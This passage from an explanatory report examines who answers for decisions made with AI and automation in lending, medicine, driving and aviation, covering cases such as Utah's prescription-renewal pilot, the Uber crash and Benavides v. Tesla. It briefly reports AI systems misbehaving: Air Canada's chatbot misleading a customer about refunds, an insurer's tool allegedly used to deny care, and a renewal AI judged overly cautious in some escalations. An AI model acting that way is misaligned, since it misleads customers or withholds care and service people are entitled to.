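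British regulators have already punished an executive over a supplier's failure, in a case that did not involve AI. In 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a company in the same corporate group. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier adequately. In particular, the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

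TSB could have postponed its scheduled move, but an AI vendor may change its model every week, sometimes without much notice. If the imaginary lender's risk committee reviews models once a month, a faulty version released just after a meeting could handle about 8,000 applications before the next meeting. With weekly changes, an annual validation would examine one of 52 versions.

Monitoring can catch a large change much sooner. With 400 applications a day and a normal approval rate of 40%, the lender expects about 160 approvals a day. If applications are independent, chance typically moves that number by about 10. A 52% approval rate means 208 approvals, or 48 more than expected. That difference is almost five times the typical variation, so an automatic alarm could detect the overtime error on the first day.

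A smaller fault is harder to see. If only eight applicants a day had overtime pay, approving all of them would add at most eight loans, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The lender could run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past applications before switching. If the result changed for 3% of them, staff would have 60 files to read, and a cluster of overtime cases would stand out.

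This works only if the vendor gives notice and keeps the old version available. A large bank may be able to insist on both, but a small lender may have to accept standard terms. Many of the firms that responded to Mills said they had limited visibility of, or control over, upstream models but expected to remain responsible for the outcomes. A manager can still limit what the model decides or refuse to use it for lending. It is reasonable to hold her accountable for that choice while better alternatives exist. But if every vendor offers the same poor terms, penalising her does little to change the behaviour of the company that controls the updates.

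The UK's critical third parties regime addresses part of this problem. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators can then oversee the services they provide to the sector. According to Freshfields, the Treasury Committee recommended designating major AI providers, and regulators can ban a designated supplier from serving UK firms as a sanction. Designation adds to the firms' own duties without replacing them. The regime is meant for suppliers on which much of the sector depends, so it would probably not cover the small vendor that confused overtime with salary, and the lender's managers would still have to find the mistake themselves.

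## Who answers for a medical decision made with AI?

A financial regulator can start with the firm that made the loan, but a patient may deal with a doctor, an insurer and a software company in the same month, and US law treats their decisions differently. In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman with diabetes has a stroke. A radiologist reads her brain scan with the help of AI. Her insurer uses a model to predict how long she will need nursing care, then stops paying for it. Once she is home, she asks a chatbot to renew her blood pressure tablets, and it sends the order to a pharmacy.

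A radiologist who uses AI to read a scan answers for the reading much as she would without it. When an insurer refuses coverage, several states require a clinician to make that decision. Whether a prescription renewal needs a clinician at all is still in dispute, and Utah began testing the question in January 2026.

### Following AI advice or rejecting it

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that her doctor fell below the standard of care and that this injured her. The standard is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. AI advice is one of those circumstances, so neither following it nor rejecting it is negligent in itself.

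Suppose software recommends double the usual dose of a drug. If a doctor gives that dose without a good medical reason and it harms the patient, she will struggle to defend herself. If she gives the usual dose, she has probably met the standard of care, even if the patient would have done better on the higher dose. The standard therefore protects doctors who ignore unusual advice, though they are most likely to learn something new from it. This could change as more doctors use AI. For example, once most radiologists use it to look for bleeding, a radiologist who works without it may have to explain why.

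Courts have decided few cases about medical decisions made with AI, so researchers have tested public reactions to invented ones. In one experiment, 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received AI advice on a chemotherapy dose, then chose a dose that harmed the patient. The AI recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. According to Medical Xpress (2021), participants judged a doctor who accepted standard advice more favourably than one who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice did not reduce a doctor's risk of liability, although legal doctrine suggests that it should. One of the researchers, Alexander Stremitzer, cautions in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that real verdicts also depend on expert testimony and on how jurors interact.

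A doctor's position looks worse when she misses something the AI caught. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, that the AI had found the abnormality, or that the AI had missed it too. When the AI had found it, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells such software. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that when radiologists miss an abnormality the AI found, it "could be worse for them" than if they had used no AI.

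Two other groups also learned how often the AI was wrong, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this weakened the effect. If the software flags 100 scans and only 10 show a bleed, for example, a good radiologist has to dismiss 90 alarms. Jurors who hear about one dismissed alarm without knowing the error rate may assume that she ignored a reliable warning.

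The order of work also matters. A follow-up experiment with 282 participants, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others learned that she had read it first without the AI and then with it. Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). That figure is relative, so if 50 jurors in 100 found against the radiologist who read the scan twice, nearly 75 would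 find against the one who read it once.

The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the visible effort. Radiologists may also be more accurate if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's, but this experiment did not test that. Together, the studies suggest that a radiologist who fears a lawsuit should rarely disagree with an alarm. If she orders more tests after every flag, many will be unnecessary and her own reading will add very little.

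### What a doctor is supposed to be able to check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a health professional instead of replacing her. It must also let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

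A program that suggests a lower dose because of a patient's poor kidney results, and displays both the results and the relevant guideline, could meet all four criteria. A program that looks for bleeding on a brain scan is a device because it analyses an image, no matter how well it explains its findings.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. In 2022 it had said that software should offer more than one recommendation. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one, if only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define this term. The guidance also no longer strictly rules out risk scores, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency made these changes without asking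 for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

The change makes some sense, since adding two bad recommendations to a good one does not make a doctor think harder. But when software does not go through FDA review, catching its errors depends more on the doctor. The condition about independent review requires the software to let her check its recommendations, but does not ensure that she has time to do so. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and receives four recommendations for each would need more than three hours a day to spend two minutes checking every one. If she skips the check and a patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software displayed its reasons.

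### An insurer's refusal to pay

An insurer that stops paying for nursing care isn't making a treatment decision, but the patient may go without treatment as a result. Legislators have been more willing to require that a person make this decision than any other in medicine.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other algorithms to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and cannot base its result solely on group data. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may approve care, so an insurer can automate the easy cases. The stricter rule for refusals is reasonable because a mistaken refusal can keep a patient from recovering, whereas the insurer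 loses money on a mistaken approval.

Other states set slightly different limits. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which leaves more room for argument about whether a reviewer may rely heavily on an automated score.

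None of these laws guarantees a careful review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 claims they refused, using a system that matched diagnoses with approved tests. Cigna disputed that account.

State laws of this kind mostly do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own health insurance, because federal law overrides them. Federal rules impose similar duties, however. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. Guidance from 2024 allows a plan to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but the plan cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. Even if patients like the woman with the stroke usually go home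 after 17 days, the plan must check her own condition on day 17, including whether she can get out of bed.

The main test of these principles is a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the tool to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

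People on social media often repeat that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In September, Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, was still correcting posts that presented the lawsuit as new. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals and perhaps two reversals. Those reversals don't show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

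In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth and let others proceed. The surviving claims concern a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients therefore do not have to prove that nH Predict is inaccurate in general. They can win by showing that the company used a prediction instead of the physician's decision it had promised.

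UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a much wider range of documents (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). In May it reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over the patients' claim that they overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence, the doctrine that courts should not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. The company has also reserved its arguments that federal Medicare law displaces all the claims, that the patients should have finished the official appeals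 process first, and that they sued the wrong party (*Joint Status Report* (2025)). No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions.

### Software that diagnoses by itself

Some medical decisions can be delegated to a machine. In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, which screens adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No specialist looks at the images before the patient gets the result.

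In the trial that led to authorisation, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association's policy on autonomous systems likewise assigns this liability to their makers, since a family doctor who cannot read retinal images could not catch the software's mistakes.

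This arrangement leaves somebody who can pay, but its scope is limited. A system that detects 87 cases in 100 misses 13 even when it works as specified, and one of those 13 patients might still have to show that the miss was a fault. The clinic also remains responsible for taking the pictures properly and acting on a referral.

AI eye examinations benefit patients who would otherwise not see a specialist. In the ACCESS trial, published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an AI examination at their regular clinic or a referral for an eye appointment. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred.

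If 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have serious retinopathy, and only 22% of the 1,000 keep a specialist appointment, even a perfect specialist would find only about 22 cases. Software that examines everyone would find about 87, with about 80 false alarms. This is a rough estimate, because it combines results from adults and young people and attendance varies from place to place, but the software would still find more cases even if it were far less accurate.

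### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Retinal screening involves one question with a small set of possible answers. Whether to renew a prescription can depend on anything that has happened to the patient since her last appointment, even though renewal looks simpler than screening.

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. Its contract with the start-up Doctronic, published as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth control, but excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

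To renew a prescription through Utah's AI pilot program, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

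The contract relaxes human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

The state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or against a physician whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. In the third phase, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request and would not face discipline for it. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies against the company, and Doctronic says its malpractice policy explicitly covers the AI.

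Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. The state found these terms four months after launch, which is a little surprising because insurance is of limited use to a patient whose contract appears to forbid the claim.

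The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons.

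The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disagreements went to a second physician, whose review could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of the agreed cases to a second physician. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

The first phase also could not reveal much about rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused a serious injury, there would be a 78% chance (0.999^250) of seeing no injuries among 250 patients with one renewal each. After all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance would still be 29%. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities.

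The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, with a physician approving every renewal. The 12-month contract ended on 24 October 2026 unless the state extended it, which the contract allows once, for up to a year.

### A clinician who signs and a clinician who answers

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before every refill, because she may need a different dose, have developed side effects or no longer benefit from the drug. A pharmacist objected in Drug Topics (2026) that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more blood pressure tablets. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so she could answer every question honestly and still be on the wrong dose.

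The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. This addressed the concern about April but not the one about the third phase, which is the purpose of the experiment.

The May memorandum makes a better case. It compares the AI with the renewals people actually get, in which a covering clinician may work through a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and without an AI renewal they may have a gap in treatment. The memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers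 every reason for not doing so, including cost and forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

On this basis the office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record for renewal, arguing that the drug list already left out the medicines for which such records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which were also on it. The board's members had a point about the details, though these did not require suspending the whole pilot.

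Mandatory sign-off makes patients wait and takes physicians away from other patients. Experiments in radiology have also found that a doctor working with AI does not always do better than the AI alone. A health system can also give some cases more of its doctors' attention than others, as Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening did when it used AI to choose which mammograms needed two readers.

A clinician can answer for a decision without signing it. A physician could be accountable for the drug list, the questions the AI asks and the rules for escalation, with her licence at risk if she ignored a pattern of errors. The nurse in charge of a night shift answers for delegated checks in much the same way. Utah's waiver protects physicians who only lend their names. The contract would be stronger if it named a physician with real authority over the system and left her open to discipline for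 how she used that authority. Digital Diagnostics needs less of this accountability because its software performs a single task, and a trial has measured how accurately it does so.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company, Nolla Health, will use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). When AI writes a first prescription, it can't rely on a clinician's earlier diagnosis or the patient's previous use of the drug, as it can with a renewal.

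## Who answers when automation drives or flies?

Someone supervising an automated car may have two seconds to react after an uneventful hour, whereas a physician reviewing a prescription renewal in Utah can take a minute. If the supervisor reacts too late, the law in most places treats her as the driver and holds her responsible. Britain plans to move much of that responsibility to a licensed company, and California has begun sending formal notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic law.

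### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation at the expense of a person who had only limited control over what went wrong.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so when a pilot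 correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

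Elish does not oppose automation, which she notes has made flying much safer. She writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability, and her handful of well-known accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame, partly because investigators had spent months on the software before the story reached the newspapers.

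### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, KQED reported, but the car did not slow down. Uber's software could not recognise pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, according to documents described by Fortune (2019). Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, and had not designed that software to alert the driver when it determined emergency braking was necessary.

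Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of several contributing factors. METRO Magazine reported that the board also criticised the "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division.

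The NTSB can explain an accident but cannot punish anyone for it. It made six recommendations, including one that federal regulators require companies to submit a safety plan before testing self-driving cars on public roads (ISHN). Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of her death, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

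The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. A car at 40 mph covers more than 100 metres in six seconds and can usually stop in less than 40 metres. A driver watching the road might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did, but would probably have had time to brake. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's idea assumes, and it was fair to hold her responsible for looking away. It is harder to defend that prosecutors charged nobody else. Uber had disabled the backup brakes, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Vasquez had to stay alert through long periods when the car did not need her, which people do badly.

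### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Unlike a safety driver, a Tesla customer is not trained or paid to supervise the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

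The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which together make up Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, and did not divide these between Tesla and McGee. Punitive damages therefore account for more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay.

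In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief on 9 July 2026 arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million.

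If the finding on fault is upheld, a warning to stay alert will not by itself protect a manufacturer whose design makes inattention likely. But the verdict took more than six years, and another jury might divide the fault differently.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Responsibility depends on whether the government has authorised a feature of the car as self-driving. The feature must be able to drive safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for, without anyone controlling the car or watching the road in order to intervene. Autopilot, as McGee used it, would fail this test. If someone has to watch the road, the car is not self-driving, and that person remains the driver with all of a driver's responsibilities.

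Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company such as the carmaker or software developer that is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that the company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the company to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, which regulations may link to the company's turnover. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

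Regulators will depend heavily on what the company tells them, so hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime. The company must nominate an individual who is responsible for that information. If the company commits such a crime, that individual is guilty too, unless she proves she took all reasonable precautions. This rule is tougher than the one for senior managers in finance, where the regulator must prove that the manager fell short. It is also much narrower, because it covers the company's disclosures and doesn't make her personally liable for how its cars drive.

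### The user-in-charge and the handover

Some self-driving features can handle only part of a journey, such as the motorway. When one is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives. Without this immunity, she would be guilty of speeding whenever the software drove too fast, because speeding is an offence even if the driver is not at fault.

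She still has to be fit and licensed to drive, stay awake in the driving seat and keep off her mobile phone. She is also responsible for insurance, seat belts, tolls and parking. If she engages the feature when the car is obviously dangerous, for example with ice all over its sensors, she commits a new offence.

Her immunity matters most when the car needs to hand back control. The car must issue a "transition demand", which gives her a fixed period to take over, and must alert her again when the period ends. If a car on the motorway issues a demand at 9:00:00 and allows 20 seconds (a figure the Act does not set), it must alert her again at 9:00:20.

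| Time | What happens | Is she liable for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:10 | The car drifts across a lane marking before she has taken the wheel | No, the period is still running |
| 9:00:15 | She takes over, but the car is already too close to a lorry and hits it | Only if she then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would |
| 9:00:25 | She has ignored the demand, and the car commits an offence | Yes, her immunity has ended |
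| 9:00:25 | She has ignored the demand, but the offence happens because the car breaks the rules for coping with an absent driver | No, the immunity continues |

The second row covers the situation the Air France pilots faced. A person who takes over from the machine in a bad position only has to do what a careful driver could do from there. But if prosecutors charge her, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the 20 seconds had not run out. The evidence will be in the car's records, which the company may hold, so her protection depends on data-sharing rules that the government has not yet written.

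### Vehicles with nobody in charge

A driverless taxi or delivery van has no user-in-charge. It needs a self-driving entity, which is responsible for the driving, and a licensed operator, whose duties resemble those of a bus company. The operator must know where its vehicles are, insure and maintain them, and detect and resolve problems during a journey. One company could hold both roles. If the roles are separate and the operator's failure was the sole cause of a traffic offence, the government cannot penalise the self-driving entity. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, though plenty of crashes will have mixed causes. Anyone who sends out a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if it kills someone.

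Besides driving, a taxi driver helps disabled passengers into the car and notices if someone collapses on the back seat. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that its transport committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers from assault, coercion or a medical emergency. The cars on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible. The government has a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, but it can't issue a permit for London without the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

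Most of the new regime is not yet in operation. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to bring it into force in 2027, about a year later than ministers first planned. The government must publish a statement of safety principles before it can authorise any vehicle. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government consulted on a draft this year, and ITS UK, an industry group, backed it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

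### California's notices

California has had driverless taxis for years, but when one ran a red light, police had no good way to respond because there was no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

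The notice carries no fine. The company must report the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for a serious violation (WheelFront). The DMV then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026).

The real tickets that critics wanted would probably achieve little. If a company runs 1,000 cars that each earn $300 a day, a $250 fine costs it less than one car's daily earnings, while a week's suspension of the fleet costs it $2.1 million. But a regulator will hesitate to suspend a fleet over a few illegal turns. The British Act gives regulators a middle option, a penalty that is large enough for a company to notice but leaves its cars on the road.

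California also grants permits in stages. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The rules therefore keep the safety driver, the role Vasquez had, but only as a step toward operating without one.

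### Levels of AI in aviation

Aviation regulators are moving more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their relationship to the person who uses them. It places software that only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision, below Level 1.

| Level | What the AI does | What it asks of the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Supports people in gathering information or deciding | Make the decision and carry it out | Software suggests a route around a storm, and the pilot chooses |
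| 2, human-AI teaming | Makes some decisions and acts on them automatically | Oversee the system and be able to step in | The AI changes altitude to avoid turbulence while the pilot supervises |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Watch remotely, or play no part during the flight | A cargo drone flies itself, and someone on the ground responds to alerts |

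EASA splits Level 2 into cooperation, in which the AI helps a person reach their goal, and collaboration, in which the two work toward a shared goal. The levels describe who does what, but do not by themselves determine who is liable. They also describe normal use, whereas Flight 447 went suddenly from highly automated flight to manual control. A pilot who supervises a Level 2 system may therefore need the full skills of one who flies without it.

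EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and opened it to comment for three months (AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025)). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives technical guidance on testing AI, human factors and ethics. It is meant to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. For Level 3, EASA has so far offered only a draft concept paper, which explores operations in which the human is remote or absent. Human supervisors are likely to remain central in European airliners for some time.

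### A supervising driver or a licensed company?

There is a good case for leaving responsibility with drivers while they still have to supervise the technology. They can brake, and they chose to engage the system. If Tesla had to pay for every crash on Autopilot, drivers like McGee would have less reason to watch the road, and manufacturers might withdraw features that prevent more accidents than they cause.

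This case weakens as the software improves. Suppose a car needs help once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will have to step in about once a year, with almost no practice and no warning. If 100,000 such drivers miss only 1% of the 120,000 times they are needed each year, there will be 1,200 failures. Each driver sees only her own lapse, but the company can see all 1,200, find what they have in common and change the software in every car. Elish notes that Google reached a similar conclusion about handovers years ago and stopped trying to build a car that relies on its driver in the hardest situations.

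A licensed company can also pay, and a regulator can easily find it. But the person in the driver's seat, who has the best view of the road, no longer has a legal reason to watch it. This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely without her, so the British approach depends on how good the authorisation test is.

Manufacturers do not have to apply for authorisation, and one that never does can go on selling its system as driver assistance, with the customer responsible for the driving. The Act makes it a crime to market such a system in a way that could persuade drivers they do not need to pay attention. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Tesla has now renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, but it does not help her perform it any better.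 Manufacturers might eventually be persuaded to accept responsibility because customers will pay more for a car they don't have to watch.

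## Who pays when an AI system harms a customer?

The Tesla verdict came to about $243 million, more than six years after the crash. In the best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. In both cases the person harmed had to find a defendant who was legally liable and could afford to pay, but many customers will find only a defendant who meets one of those conditions.

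### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

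Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week and exchanged emails with Air Canada for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

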